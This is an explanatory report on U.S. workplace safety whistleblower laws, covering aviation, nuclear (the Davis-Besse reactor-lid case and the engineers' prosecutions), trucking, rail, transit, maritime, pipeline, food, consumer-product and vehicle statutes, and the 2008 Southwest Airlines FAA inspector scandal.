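In 2006, a divided Second Circuit refused to enforce a preliminary order in *Bechtel v. Competitive Technologies*, a case under a securities law that uses AIR21's procedures. One judge thought the text gave courts no power to enforce preliminary orders, another found that OSHA had treated the employer unfairly, and the third dissented. The same year, a federal court in Oklahoma declined to enforce a reinstatement order against American Airlines in *Rollins*. But as the U.S. Department of Labor notes, a Labor Department judge had already dismissed that worker's complaint, so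 *Rollins* is weak evidence of what courts would do while a case is still pending.

In February 2025 the National Whistleblower Center, an advocacy group, began a campaign to let courts enforce these orders. Lee (2025) wrote in *NWC Launches Campaign to Close Loophole in Aviation Whistleblower Safety* that the gap had let manufacturers such as Boeing ignore reinstatement orders for decades. The group also asked President Trump to order OSHA to hire more staff and meet its 60-day limit. Lee cited Barnett's case, but it illustrates delay better than the enforcement gap, because he had retired and none of the orders on the judge's docket concerns reinstatement. The proposals would not have helped Petitt get back to work either, because OSHA ruled against her. A kick-out would have let both go to court, but the campaign did not ask for one.

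### Whether claims are too easy to bring

Seyfarth's *Airline Industry Whistleblower Claims* (2026), a brochure from a law firm that represents airlines, instead describes AIR21 as a fast-growing source of litigation, partly because claims are easy to bring. The brochure advertises the firm's services and gives no figures for the growth, but filing is easy. A worker can complain by telephone without a lawyer and risks paying at most $1,000 of the employer's legal fees, even for a frivolous claim. Defending a case can cost far more. Seyfarth describes a three-week hearing with dozens of witnesses, involving a pilot whom an airline had sent for a fitness evaluation after she failed training.

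The airline won that case, and the judge found that the pilot had not shown retaliation. Seyfarth chose its other examples from its successes, and in most of them judges dismissed the claims before a hearing. Judges could therefore dismiss weak cases without a hearing, including six complaints from one repeat filer.

Raising the $1,000 limit would discourage some of those filings. It could also deter workers who have sound claims but cannot predict how an investigator will judge them. OSHA found insufficient evidence for Petitt's complaint, and she needed a hearing and an appeal to prove it.

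## Davis-Besse and the prosecution of plant engineers, 2000 to 2010

Like Petitt and Barnett, Andrew Siemaszko, an engineer at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio, said that his employer had punished him for reporting safety violations. But a federal jury convicted him of lying to the NRC. In April 2000 he had asked that the plant not restart until workers cleaned the reactor's lid. In 2001 he helped prepare letters that persuaded the NRC to let the plant keep running. In March 2002 workers found that acid had eaten a hole through the lid's steel.

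### Acid on the reactor lid

The reactor heats water to about 600 degrees Fahrenheit at a pressure of about 2,000 pounds per square inch, according to the Justice Department's *Firstenergy Nuclear Operating Company to Pay $28 Million* (2006). The water contains boric acid, which absorbs neutrons and helps operators control the reaction. Control rods, which also absorb neutrons, enter the reactor through 69 nozzles, tubes about four inches wide that pass through the lid.

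In the Sixth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Ohio, Gibbons (2010) explained in *United States v. Siemaszko* how a leak could damage the reactor lid. Water that escapes through a cracked nozzle flashes to steam and leaves boric acid on the lid. The acid does not corrode the stainless steel on the lid's inner surface, but it does corrode the rest, which is about 6.5 inches of carbon steel.

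Davis-Besse also had a long history of leaks from flanges, the joints above the lid, which left boric acid on the lid. Engineers blamed the flanges for the deposits they saw in 1996, 1998 and 2000. To check, they had to push a camera through small openings around the lid's lower edge. The gap between the steel and the insulation was only two inches at the top of the dome, and the camera could not see the nozzles there.

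The cavity beside one of those nozzles was 5 to 7 inches long and 4 to 5 inches wide, and it went all the way through the carbon steel, according to the NRC (2005). Only the stainless steel lining, 0.2 to 0.3 inches thick, still held back the water. Workers found a smaller cavity near another nozzle.

The lining held, but nobody can be sure how much longer it would have. By 2006 the NRC was saying the lid had been on the verge of rupturing, according to the Toledo Blade's *FirstEnergy to pay $28 million fine for lying*. A trade-press report, World Nuclear News' *Siemaszko found guilty in Davis-Besse case*, called the original fault "manageable" and said the plant had remained safe. A rupture would have released reactor water into the containment building, and the plant's emergency systems would have had to cope with the loss.

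### The 2000 cleaning

When the plant shut down for refueling in April 2000, red and brown boric acid was streaming out of the openings in the lid. Peter Mainhardt, who had led the 1998 inspection, photographed it. He said he gave the pictures to his supervisors and to the NRC's resident inspector, who did not recall receiving them.

Siemaszko was in charge of the cleaning. On April 17 he opened a condition report, the plant's form for recording a problem, and placed a restraint on the lid, which meant that action was required before the plant could restart. He noted that the lid had to be free of deposits for a proper inspection of the nozzles. His crew loosened the crust with hot water and knocked off chunks with bars, but a thick layer remained near the top.

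On April 25 Siemaszko wrote on the work order that the job was "performed without deviation." The condition report stated that the crew had removed the deposits and found no damage from the acid. Two days later David Geisen, an engineering manager, lifted the restraint. According to Gibbons, Geisen said that workers would clean off all the deposits before the restart, but they did not. The NRC said that the company lifted the restraint partly because of what Siemaszko had written.

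### Five letters to the NRC

In early 2001, engineers at the Oconee plant in South Carolina, which has a similar design, found cracks running around the nozzles. Such a crack can let the pressure blow a nozzle out of the lid. On August 3 the NRC issued a bulletin that listed Davis-Besse among the plants most likely to have these cracks. The agency wanted these plants to inspect every nozzle by December 31 or justify waiting. It also asked what earlier inspections had found and what had blocked the view.

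FirstEnergy, the plant's operator, wanted to keep the plant running until its next refueling, in the spring of 2002. A director testified that stopping early would have wasted fuel, cost money and meant a Christmas outage. Between September and November the company sent the five letters that prosecutors later called false. The first said that the narrow gap at the top of the lid "does not impede visual inspection." On September 28 the NRC urged the company to consider shutting down before the end of the year.

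The company's argument came to depend on the 1996 inspection, because deposits had hidden many nozzles in the two later ones. If every nozzle had been sound in 1996, no crack could have started before that May. The company calculated that a crack would take seven and a half years to reach a dangerous size, which would be long after the planned shutdown.

Siemaszko prepared a table of what each inspection had shown, and an expert for the prosecution later went through the videos nozzle by nozzle. The comparison below comes from the opinion in Geisen's appeal, which the NRC (2010) attached to a filing.

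| Inspection | Nozzles the company said it viewed (of 69) | Nozzles visible on video | Nozzles visible well enough for the NRC's standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1996 | 65 | 51 | 28 |
| 1998 | 50 | 43 | 18 |
| 2000 | 45 | 23 | 5 |

The company also sent photographs with captions by Geisen. The photographs left out the large deposits, and some were copies of other images with changed labels, according to the NRC (2006). On November 8 Geisen showed NRC staff parts of the inspection videos. One of the staff, Allen Hiser, testified that Geisen skipped through the 1996 tape and did not play the 2000 tape, which he said was "even worse." Geisen testified that he had played the whole 1996 tape. Six days later Siemaszko met the staff and told them he was "at peace in his soul" about the 2000 inspection, according to the Justice Department's *Former FENOC Employee Convicted for Concealing Information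 from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (2008).

NRC staff still recommended an immediate shutdown, the Toledo Blade reported, but senior officials overrode them and agreed to a compromise. Davis-Besse could run until February 16, 2002, about six weeks before its planned shutdown, and workers would then inspect every nozzle. Ultrasonic tests during that shutdown found cracks. Workers discovered the cavity by chance on March 6, when one of the cracked nozzles moved.

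### Penalties for the company and its engineers

The plant stayed shut for two years. FirstEnergy spent about $605 million on a new lid, other changes and replacement power. In 2005 the NRC fined it $5.45 million, then a record. In January 2006 the company agreed to pay another $28 million, including $4.3 million for community projects, and in return the government deferred prosecution. FirstEnergy admitted that prosecutors could prove its employees had knowingly made false statements to the NRC on its behalf.

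A grand jury indicted Geisen, Siemaszko and Rodney Cook, a contractor who had coordinated the letters. The US attorney said there was not enough evidence to charge more senior officials. Prasoon Goyal, the engineer who led the 1996 inspection, avoided trial by signing a deferred prosecution agreement and cooperating. The government offered Geisen similar terms, which would have required him to admit that he deliberately caused false statements, but he refused.

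In October 2007 a jury acquitted Cook and convicted Geisen on three of five counts. Geisen had approved a memo in June 2001 that said leakage had prevented a detailed inspection of the nozzles the year before. He testified that he had not known the letters were false. The trial judge called it "a close case" and sentenced him to three years of probation, including four months of home confinement, and ordered him to pay a $7,500 fine and do community service. A second jury convicted Siemaszko on three counts in August 2008. He received three years of probation and a $4,500 fine.

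The Sixth Circuit upheld both convictions on July 15, 2010. One of the three judges, Gilbert Merritt, would have given Geisen a new trial. Four prosecution witnesses had told the jury about their dealings with prosecutors, but the trial judge did not let Geisen say that he had turned down a deal. Merritt thought jurors might therefore have concluded that Geisen was guiltier than the witnesses.

### The work bans

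The NRC can also ban individuals from the work it licenses. It banned Siemaszko for five years in April 2005. He asked for a hearing, which was put on hold for the criminal case. In 2009 he agreed to a settlement that kept the ban in place until April 2010, according to the NRC's *Atomic Safety and Licensing Board Approves Settlement in Siemaszko Case* (2009). Goyal received a one-year ban.

Geisen's five-year ban took effect immediately in January 2006, and he lost an engineering job at a Wisconsin nuclear plant because of it. He contested the ban before the Atomic Safety and Licensing Board, the NRC's panel of judges. A majority set it aside in August 2009, although a jury had already convicted him over the same events. The NRC's commissioners upheld the board's decision a year later, six weeks after the Sixth Circuit upheld the conviction.

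The difference probably lies in what each case required the government to prove about Geisen's state of mind. The NRC's order accused him of knowing that the company's answers were incomplete and inaccurate. The trial judge also allowed the jury to convict if Geisen was aware of a high probability that the answers were false and deliberately avoided learning the truth.

His victory had little practical effect because the ban had already lasted more than three and a half years and his probation separately barred him from nuclear work. He asked the NRC to pay more than $250,000 in legal costs. The Atomic Safety and Licensing Board's *Memorandum and Order (Denying Application for Attorneys' Fees)* (2011) denied the request, holding that the law on such payments did not cover his case and that the NRC staff had been justified in bringing it.

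### Siemaszko as whistleblower and defendant

FirstEnergy fired Siemaszko and Goyal in September 2002 for giving the NRC misleading information. Siemaszko filed a whistleblower complaint and said that managers had ignored his demands for more work on the lid in 2000. Two advocacy groups, the Union of Concerned Scientists and Ohio Citizen Action, joined his challenge to the NRC ban and accused the agency of helping the company make him a scapegoat. A Greenpeace analyst said that indicting him was like shooting the messenger.

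Some of the evidence supports them. Siemaszko put a hold on the restart, and a manager lifted it. Siemaszko said that Geisen and a compliance supervisor dictated the footnotes to his table. The supervisor did not remember this, but he recalled deleting a caveat that four nozzles had been hidden in 1996. The company also treated Geisen more gently than Siemaszko. It told Geisen that he had not engaged in deliberate misconduct and promised to pay for a lawyer unless it later found that he had.

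The evidence that Siemaszko misled the NRC is stronger. He first told colleagues that he had inspected 95 percent of the nozzles in 2000, then "the majority," then 90 percent. Mainhardt testified that Siemaszko later admitted telling him the lid was clean "so you wouldn't bother me anymore." Goyal testified that after the firings Siemaszko proposed a story in which Goyal had inspected 60 percent of the lid and Siemaszko the other 40.

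Siemaszko made the most damaging admission during the investigation of his own complaint. Eric Calhoun, who investigated it for the government, asked whether he had given the NRC misleading information. Siemaszko said yes, and added that the company had seen him as a hero and paid him a $1,000 bonus. The Labor Department dismissed the complaint, and Calhoun later testified for the prosecution.

On appeal, Siemaszko argued that other people had rewritten his drafts and that any errors came from inexperience. The Sixth Circuit asked only whether a rational jury could have convicted him on the evidence, and a single false statement was enough to support each count. Judge Gibbons agreed that negligence is not a crime but found plenty of evidence that Siemaszko knew his statements were false. His table said, for example, that the 1996 video gave no indication of which part of the lid it showed,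 but the technicians had called out location numbers, and Siemaszko owned a map that used them.

The court also upheld Siemaszko's conviction over a letter that he had not written or reviewed. The letter's author had calculated the risk of a crack from bad data in Siemaszko's table, so the jury could find that Siemaszko had caused the false statement.

Section 211, the nuclear whistleblower statute, would have protected Siemaszko if the company had fired him for his condition report of April 2000, but not for what he wrote afterward. NRC rules require companies to give the agency complete and accurate information, and an employer that fires someone for breaking that rule has a strong defense even if the same person once raised a valid concern. If Siemaszko had corrected his table with the NRC in November 2001, the law would have protected that report but would not have excused the original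 falsehood. Aviation has separate programs for people who report their own mistakes, but they don't cover deliberate deception.

### Why no report stopped the plant

Employees had put the problem in writing several times. After the 1996 inspection, Goyal reported that he had seen only 50 or 60 percent of the lid. He recommended cutting access doors so that workers could inspect and clean it, but the company never installed them. The 1998 report described an uneven layer of acid covering most of the lid.

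The distinction between hazards and violations made little difference at Davis-Besse. Goyal's 1996 report covered both. He wrote that nobody could see the lid properly and that the plant could not fully carry out its own procedure for controlling boric acid. Retaliation law helps when a company punishes someone for a report, but FirstEnergy mostly left these reports unanswered. A safety-conscious work environment does not ensure that anyone acts on workers' reports either.

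Each report also attributed the deposits to leaking flanges, a reassuring explanation for managers. The only formal barrier to restarting was Siemaszko's restraint, which a manager could remove.

Goyal had the best chance to stop the plant in 2001. He repeatedly told Cook and Siemaszko that their claims about the inspections were too strong, and at first he refused to sign the approval sheet for the first letter. He signed after Siemaszko assured him in person that the whole lid was visible. If he had kept refusing and explained that the letter would mislead the NRC, section 211 would probably have protected his refusal. Because he signed, he lost his job and became a potential defendant.

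He could also have gone to the NRC, whose staff already wanted the plant shut down but lacked evidence against the company's account. The agency's own review found that it had failed to put together the information it had, according to Nuclear Engineering International. But Hiser testified that when he watched the inspection tapes in 2002, they showed far more boric acid than the company had led him to expect. The NRC later said it would probably have ordered an immediate shutdown if it had known the truth about the 2000 cleaning. Any employee could have given it that evidence before the compromise by sending it the full tape from that year.

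## Rail, trucking, pipeline, food and consumer-product laws, 1982 to 2012

In 1982 Congress forbade companies to punish truck drivers for certain refusals to drive. A truck stays parked until somebody agrees to drive it, so a driver has more control than Andrew Siemaszko had at Davis-Besse, where a manager lifted the restraint he had placed on the reactor lid. Over the next thirty years Congress passed laws against retaliation in shipping, aviation, pipelines, public transit, consumer products, food and motor vehicles, and rewrote an older one for railroads.

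Concern about lead in children's toys led to the consumer-product law of 2008, according to Zuckerman Law's *Consumer Product Safety Whistleblower Protection Law*. The rail amendments and the transit law were part of a 2007 act that carried out recommendations of the 9/11 Commission (OSHA, 2015), which probably explains why both cover security as well as safety. The protection for car workers was one section of a 2012 act that provided more than $105 billion for surface transportation (OSHA, 2016). The Congressional Research Service's *Survey of Federal Whistleblower and Anti-Retaliation Laws* (2013) covers forty such laws.

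### Truck drivers

The Surface Transportation Assistance Act protects drivers, mechanics, freight handlers and others whose work directly affects the safety of commercial vehicles. It covers independent contractors while they are driving, but not government employees. OSHA's *Investigator’s Desk Aid to the Surface Transportation Assistance Act (STAA)* (2019) explains that a vehicle counts as commercial if it weighs at least 10,001 pounds, is designed for more than 10 people, or carries enough hazardous material to need warning placards.

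The current text, in OSHA's *Surface Transportation Assistance Act (STAA)*, protects a driver who refuses to drive because the trip would break a federal safety rule (the violation clause). It also protects a driver who refuses because the vehicle is in a dangerous state and he has a "reasonable apprehension of serious injury" to himself or other people (the hazard clause).

The Employment Law Group, a law firm, has described a refusal that closely fits the hazard clause. In 2009 a driver for a company called Rowan told his supervisor that his dump truck was leaking brake fluid. The brake pedal had gone all the way to the floor, and he had almost hit a car. A manager promised a repair before the next delivery. When the driver found that nobody had made the repair, he refused to drive.

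The danger has to come from the vehicle, as it did here from the brakes. The driver's fear also has to be reasonable, which under the statute means that a reasonable person "in the circumstances then confronting the employee" would see a real danger of accident, injury or serious harm to health. A brake pedal that sinks to the floor easily meets that test. The test depends on what the driver faced at the time, so he would still have been protected if a later inspection had found the brakes sound.

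Finally, the driver must have asked the employer to correct the condition and failed to get it corrected. Drivers can easily fail to meet this requirement by refusing too early. If Rowan's driver had refused as soon as the manager promised a repair, days before the next delivery, he would have struggled to show that he could not get the truck repaired. Instead, he waited, checked the truck, and found it still leaking. OSHA found reasonable cause to believe that Rowan had broken the law, and the remedy included wages and compensatory damages.

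The violation clause would have been riskier for him. Federal rules forbid driving a truck that fails their equipment requirements, but he would have had to prove that his truck failed them. OSHA tells its investigators that a reasonable belief is not enough under this clause, citing a 2013 appeals court decision. A driver who is wrong about the violation is not protected for refusing to drive unless the hazard clause applies.

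The violation clause is more useful when the danger does not come from the truck's condition. A federal rule bars people from driving when illness or fatigue makes it unsafe, so an exhausted driver can refuse to drive. Drivers can also refuse a schedule that would require them to speed or to exceed the limits on driving hours. In one of OSHA's examples, an employer orders a driver to take a load from New York to Georgia in 20 hours. The trip needs about 14 hours of driving, and the rules require a 10-hour break after 11 hours of driving, so it cannot lawfully be finished in less than about 24 hours. The driver may refuse to set off.

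Reports get less protection than refusals to drive. To be protected, a complaint must relate to a "violation" of a vehicle safety or security rule, though OSHA accepts a reasonable belief that there was one. Suppose a driver thinks a trailer's hitch is dangerous but knows it meets every federal standard. If he asks the company to replace it, the company says no, and he refuses to drive, the hazard clause protects him. If the company fires him for asking, before he has refused to drive, the wording does not clearly protect him. Nor does it clearly protect a mechanic who writes a memo about the hitch.

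A driver may still have a case when the law does not protect the refusal to drive. Drivers usually complain before they refuse, and OSHA tells its investigators to check whether the company punished an earlier, protected complaint and then gave the refusal as its reason.

The trucking law allows punitive damages of up to $250,000. It also avoids a weakness in AIR21, the aviation law, whose enforcement clause refers only to final orders. If a trucking company disobeys any order made under the complaint procedure, including one for preliminary reinstatement, the Labor Department must sue to enforce it. The transit, pipeline, consumer-product and motor-vehicle laws repeat AIR21's narrower wording.

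### Railroad workers

Federal law has protected railroad workers since 1980, including those who reasonably refused hazardous work. OSHA (2012) explained that until 2007 they had to take their cases to the National Railroad Adjustment Board or a similar body, under the law that governs railroad labor disputes. Amendments that year moved these cases to the Labor Department and greatly widened the protection.

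The statute now forbids railroads to punish an employee for "reporting, in good faith, a hazardous safety or security condition." This clause is broader than the one on reporting violations. A worker who reports a violation must reasonably believe it occurred, and must tell a government agency, Congress, a supervisor or someone else with authority to deal with it. The hazard clause requires only good faith and does not list who must receive the report. Ruth Haldane, the fictional track inspector whose rail joints worked loose in cold weather, would not need to find a rule against the design to be protected.

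The railroad law's clause on violations binds railroads, their contractors and subcontractors, and railroad officers and employees. Its hazard clause leaves out contractors and subcontractors, so a welder whom a contracting firm fires for reporting a dangerous but lawful joint may have no claim under that clause. The omission could be an accident, because the transit law, which Congress passed in the same act, includes contractors in its hazard clause.

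Railroad workers can also refuse dangerous work, but the danger must meet a stricter test than for truck drivers. It must be imminent and leave no alternative to refusing, while a driver needs to face only "a real danger." However, the driver must have asked the employer to correct the problem, while the railroad worker has to give notice only "where possible."

A separate clause lets workers who inspect or repair equipment, track or structures refuse to authorize their use, under the same strict conditions. If Haldane found the bolts nearly out an hour before a passenger train was due, she could refuse to release the track. If the bolts were loosening over several weeks, the railroad would have time to fix them, so the law would protect her for reporting them but probably not for refusing to release the track.

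A railroad may not punish an employee for reporting a work injury or illness, and in 2008 Congress forbade discipline for requesting medical care or following a doctor's treatment plan. The statute defines discipline to include bringing charges, putting someone on probation and noting a reprimand on the employee's record. Railroads must also arrange prompt transport to a hospital if an injured worker asks for it. They may still keep an employee off the job under medical fitness-for-duty standards.

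An injury report does not have to allege a hazard or a violation, so a brakeman who slips from a ladder can report the fall without knowing what caused it. Railroads have often punished workers for such reports. SMART Union, which represents rail workers, wrote in an undated note that OSHA had cited numerous railroads over several years and ordered them to pay injured workers who had been harassed or intimidated.

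### Transit workers and seamen

OSHA's *National Transit Systems Security Act (NTSSA)* shows that the transit law closely follows the rail law on hazards and refusals. The transit law's hazard clause does not mention good faith. But the law has no clause on injury reports or medical care, so a bus mechanic who reports only that he hurt his back has to rely on another law, perhaps section 11(c) of the general workplace safety law.

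Seamen have had their own whistleblower law since 1984. According to OSHA's *Seaman's Protection Act, 46 U.S.C. §2114 (SPA)*, it protects a seaman who in good faith reports what he or she believes is a violation of maritime safety law to the Coast Guard or another federal agency. That clause does not mention reports to the ship's owner, but the clauses on reporting injuries and sexual harassment or assault do, so an employer can argue that Congress left the owner out of the safety clause on purpose.

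OSHA works around this gap in its fact sheet on the law, which treats a report to the employer as protected if the seaman says he plans to go to the authorities or has a history of doing so. The fact sheet also counts a complaint to the captain as part of a proceeding to enforce maritime safety law. The Labor Department made much the same argument for nuclear inspectors in the 1980s, when three appeals courts considered it and one rejected it.

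Congress later added protection for a seaman who refuses duties because of a reasonable fear of serious injury to himself, other seamen or the public (OSHA, 2016). The danger need not come from the vessel's condition, so an order to work on deck in a violent storm could qualify. As in trucking, the seaman must first have asked the employer to correct the unsafe condition.

### Pipeline workers

The pipeline law of 2002 combines AIR21's phrase "violation or alleged violation" with most of the list of protected activities in section 211, the nuclear statute. As set out in OSHA's *Pipeline Safety Improvement (PSIA)*, it ends with the same vague catch-all as the nuclear law, so an engineer who thinks a lawful pipeline design is dangerous has the same uncertain argument for protection as a nuclear engineer.

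In practice, the Labor Department has accepted reports that closely resemble hazard reports. OSHA's *Investigator’s Desk Aid to the Pipeline Safety Improvement Act (PSIA)* (2022) describes a trainee at a gas utility who told his instructors that they should teach how to perform certain procedures safely. He did not say that anyone had broken a rule. The department found his comments protected because federal rules required the training and he reasonably believed that the training did not adequately cover safety.

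Pipeline workers may refuse only practices they reasonably believe are unlawful, and they must tell the employer what is illegal about the practice. One welder refused to work on a rusted section of pipe because he thought it unfit to carry gas. He refused again after the employer had investigated, proposed a solution and explained why the work was safe. The department found that the law protected only his first refusal.

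The pipeline whistleblower law does not cover all pipeline workers. Gathering lines carry oil and gas from wells to processing plants or larger pipelines, and many are exempt from federal pipeline regulation. If a company works only on unregulated gathering lines, the law generally does not protect its workers when they report a danger.

Until December 2020, pipeline workers, like aviation workers, could not move a delayed case to federal court. Congress then allowed this after 210 days, in an amendment reproduced in Zuckerman Law's *Section 116 of the Protecting our Infrastructure of Pipelines and Enhancing Safety*. The current statute also bars employers from enforcing pre-dispute agreements to arbitrate these claims.

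### Consumer products and food

The consumer-product law protects reports of anything the employee "reasonably believes to be a violation" of the laws that the Consumer Product Safety Commission enforces. The food law uses the same phrase for violations of the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. Both protect reports to employers, the federal government and state attorneys general. Both also expressly protect reports that employees make in the ordinary course of their duties, as well as those they make on their own initiative. Nuclear quality inspectors, whose job was to find faults, had to go to court over whether reports made as part of their duties were protected.

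Both laws require the employee to believe there was a violation, but OSHA's examples suggest that a serious danger will often be enough to support that belief. In OSHA's *Investigator’s Desk Aid to the Consumer Product Safety Improvement Act (CPSIA)* (2020), an associate at a membership club tells his supervisor that customers are cutting themselves on the sharp lining of its trash cans. An appliance worker tells a state attorney general that gas ranges could turn on by themselves. OSHA counts both reports as protected without naming a rule that either product breaks.

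The guide also gives an example of an employee who is wrong about the law. A designer of running gloves finds that a cheap fabric does not meet federal flammability standards. His supervisor insists on using it, he contacts the Commission, and the company fires him the next day. The Commission then decides that the standards do not apply to gloves. The law still protects him if his mistake was reasonable.

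Food law goes further because it makes unsafe food illegal in general terms. OSHA's *Investigator's Desk Aid to the FDA Food Safety Modernization Act (FSMA)* (2022) explains that food counts as "adulterated" if it contains a harmful substance, or if insanitary conditions may have contaminated it. If a grocery worker refuses to put out sandwiches because the cheese sat unrefrigerated for more than a day, OSHA treats the refusal as protected as long as he reasonably believes the sandwiches are unsafe. He does not need to know any temperature rule. The same goes for a laboratory worker's complaint that a test does not reliably detect salmonella in peanut butter, even though it concerns the testing method and not any particular jar.

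The food law covers restaurants, grocery stores, farms and testing laboratories. It does not cover a meat, poultry or egg plant under mandatory Agriculture Department inspection unless the business also handles food that the Food and Drug Administration regulates.

### Motor vehicles

The 2012 law applies to vehicle manufacturers, parts suppliers and dealerships. It protects information about "any motor vehicle defect," about noncompliance, and about violations of the duty to report safety problems to the government. OSHA's *Investigator’s Desk Aid to the Moving Ahead for Progress* (2020) defines "defect" broadly, as a defect in the performance, construction, components or material of a vehicle or its equipment. Because a car can meet every federal standard and still have a defect, the law protects more than reports of noncompliance.

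In one of OSHA's examples, an engineer at a parts maker learns that a steering column fault accidentally sets off the driver's airbag. The company decides not to report it because a recall would cost too much, so he tells the government himself. The law protects him even if no one identifies a safety standard that the column violates. An engineer at an aircraft manufacturer who reported a similar flaw under AIR21 would need to connect it to a violation.

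OSHA's *Moving Ahead for Progress in the 21st Century Act (MAP-21)* shows that a worker may refuse only an activity that he reasonably believes to be illegal. An assembler who refuses to install a defective but lawful part therefore has less protection than a colleague who reports it.

### How the laws compare

The years, filing limits and remedies below come from the current statutes and OSHA's chart. The last column follows their wording, which courts may read more narrowly or broadly.

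| Industry | Year | Days to file | Kick-out | Punitive damages | Hazards protected without a violation? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear (section 211) | 1978, rewritten 1992 | 180 | After 365 days | No | Uncertain, only through the last item on the list |
| Trucking | 1982 | 180 | After 210 days | Up to $250,000 | Refusals yes, reports no |
| Seamen | 1984 | 180 | After 210 days | Up to $250,000 | Refusals yes, reports no |
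| Aviation (AIR21) | 2000 | 90 | None | No | No |
| Pipelines | 2002 | 180 | After 210 days | No | Uncertain, only through the last item on the list |
| Rail | 1980, rewritten 2007 | 180 | After 210 days | Up to $250,000 | Yes, reports and refusals |
| Public transit | 2007 | 180 | After 210 days | Up to $250,000 | Yes, reports and refusals |
| Consumer products | 2008 | 180 | After 210 days, or within 90 days of OSHA's findings | No | Only with a reasonable belief in a violation |
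| Food | 2011 | 180 | After 210 days, or within 90 days of OSHA's findings | No | Only with a reasonable belief in a violation |
| Motor vehicles | 2012 | 180 | After 210 days | No | Reports of defects yes, refusals no |

Rail and transit workers have the fullest protection for hazard reports. Car workers come next, as long as the hazard is a defect in a vehicle or its equipment. The aviation, nuclear and pipeline laws refer to alleged violations, while the consumer-product and food laws refer to a reasonable belief in one. OSHA applies the reasonable-belief test to all five, which makes this difference less important.

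For workers under those five laws, protection depends a good deal on how much the underlying safety code forbids. A cook and an aircraft engineer may both report something dangerous that no specific rule mentions. The cook is probably reporting a violation, because selling unsafe food is illegal, but the engineer may not be if the design passed every test that the Federal Aviation Administration required. Legislators who want to protect hazard reports can either name hazards in the whistleblower law or write a broad safety duty into the underlying code, though such a duty helps only workers in the industries it covers.

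Protection for reporting hazards varied from law to law rather than growing steadily. The 1982 trucking law covered some hazard reports, AIR21 left them out in 2000, the 2007 rail law protected them, and the 2011 food law protected only reports of violations. Drafters seem to have worked from whichever earlier law was closest. The transit law resembles the rail law, the food law resembles the consumer-product law, and the pipeline law borrows from both the aviation and nuclear laws.

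Of these ten laws, only the four for truck drivers, seamen, railroad workers and transit workers allow punitive damages. The same four protect a refusal to work based on danger alone. Congress may have given these workers more freedom to stop because they often ride in the vehicle they are worried about. Only the other six laws remove protection from an employee who deliberately breaks a safety rule without the employer's direction. Under the four transport workers' laws, an employer can still argue that it punished the violation and not the report.

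## FAA inspectors and the 2008 Southwest Airlines scandal

AIR21 protects people who work for airlines and aircraft makers, but not the FAA inspectors who check their work. In 2007 two of those inspectors, Charalambe "Bobby" Boutris and Douglas Peters, objected when an FAA supervisor let Southwest Airlines fly dozens of airplanes that had missed mandatory safety inspections. They faced pressure from inside the agency, although the airline may have started some of it.

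### The skipped inspections

An airworthiness directive is a binding FAA order to find or fix an unsafe condition in a type of aircraft. The directive Southwest missed dealt with metal fatigue. The cabin is pressurized and depressurized on every flight, which can cause small cracks in the fuselage after thousands of flights. In 1988 an Aloha Airlines 737 lost a large part of its fuselage at 24,000 feet, and one person died.

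The FAA issued the directive in response to that accident, according to *Review of FAA's Safety Oversight of Airlines* (2008), an audit by the Office of Inspector General of the Department of Transportation (DOT), the FAA's parent department. The directive required operators to check the fuselage of an older 737 for cracks every 4,500 flights once the plane had made 35,000 flights.

On March 14, 2007, Southwest discovered that 46 airplanes had missed these checks. The next day it told the FAA's principal maintenance inspector for the airline, Douglas Gawadzinski (named in The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Southwest whistle blowers testify*, 2008). FAA policy required the airline to ground the airplanes, and Gawadzinski had to make sure that it did. The airplanes instead made 1,451 more flights over the next eight days, carrying about 145,000 passengers. Several landed more than once at airports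 where Southwest could have inspected them. When the airline did inspect the airplanes, it found cracks in five.

The inspector general estimated that by the end of the eight days, the airplanes had flown in violation for up to nine months and carried 6 million passengers. The FAA counted 59,791 flights in all, according to AviationPros' *FAA Settles Southwest Airlines Civil Penalty for $7.5 Million*.

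### How a disclosure program excused the violation

An airline can avoid a penalty by reporting its own violation through the FAA's Voluntary Disclosure Reporting Program, provided it stops the violation at once and corrects the underlying cause. The FAA argues that the program helps it find problems its inspectors would otherwise miss.

Gawadzinski encouraged Southwest to use the program, and the FAA accepted its report on March 19. Southwest stated that it now complied with the directive, meaning it had inspected or grounded every affected airplane. But Boutris, Peters and Southwest officials all said Gawadzinski had knowingly let the airplanes keep flying after that date.

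The program made this easy because one inspector could both accept a disclosure and close it without a manager reading it. Southwest's regulatory compliance manager, who ran both the airline's compliance with directives and its voluntary disclosures, was a former FAA inspector. He had reported to Gawadzinski at the agency and moved to Southwest within two weeks of leaving.

Earlier disclosures had not led to lasting fixes to Southwest's system. Between December 2006 and June 2008, the airline violated four directives eight times, and the FAA repeatedly accepted its proposed solutions.

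### What happened to the two inspectors

Boutris testified that he found the problems by reviewing aircraft records, according to PBS's *FAA Inspectors Claim Agency Was Lax on Safety Enforcement*. One of the two men had raised concerns about Southwest's handling of directives as early as 2003, and in 2006 he began urging the FAA to review the airline's whole system. The agency had last done so in 1999 and did not start another review until the 2007 disclosure became public.

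After one of the men spoke up, someone filed an anonymous hotline complaint against him. The manager of the FAA's Southwest office told the inspector general's staff that Gawadzinski had said a Southwest representative sent it. The complaint contained no specific charge and nobody ever substantiated it, but the FAA took the inspector off oversight work for five months while it investigated. Gawadzinski, who admitted letting the airplanes fly, kept at least some of his oversight duties during this period, though the FAA moved him to another office.

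Peters testified that a former manager came into his office, said the family in his photographs was what mattered most, and then told him that his actions could put his job at risk (CBS News' *FAA Whistleblower Says He Was Threatened*). By the time of the hearing, Peters was inspecting Boeing 757s, which Southwest did not fly.

The inspector general found a similar case at Northwest Airlines. After the airline complained about an experienced inspector, FAA managers gave him desk work and barred him from overseeing the airline on its premises. They told him that none of his safety concerns had merit, although some were valid. AIR21 provides no remedy for this tactic, because the airline complains to the inspector's boss instead of punishing him itself.

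### The law for federal employees

Federal employees have their own statute, the Whistleblower Protection Act of 1989, which Congress strengthened in 2012. It protects those who disclose what they reasonably believe is evidence of a violation of law, gross mismanagement, a gross waste of funds, an abuse of authority, or a "substantial and specific danger to public health or safety." AIR21 has no counterpart to the last category.

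The engineer who expects an FAA-approved bracket to crack after ten years would therefore be better protected working for the FAA than for the manufacturer, because she could rely on the danger clause.

She would still have to show that the danger was substantial and specific. A general worry about new materials is not specific, and her managers could argue that a crack ten years away is too remote. The hazard clause in the rail statute has no such requirement. Boutris and Peters did not need the danger clause, because the airline had violated a directive and an FAA supervisor had helped it.

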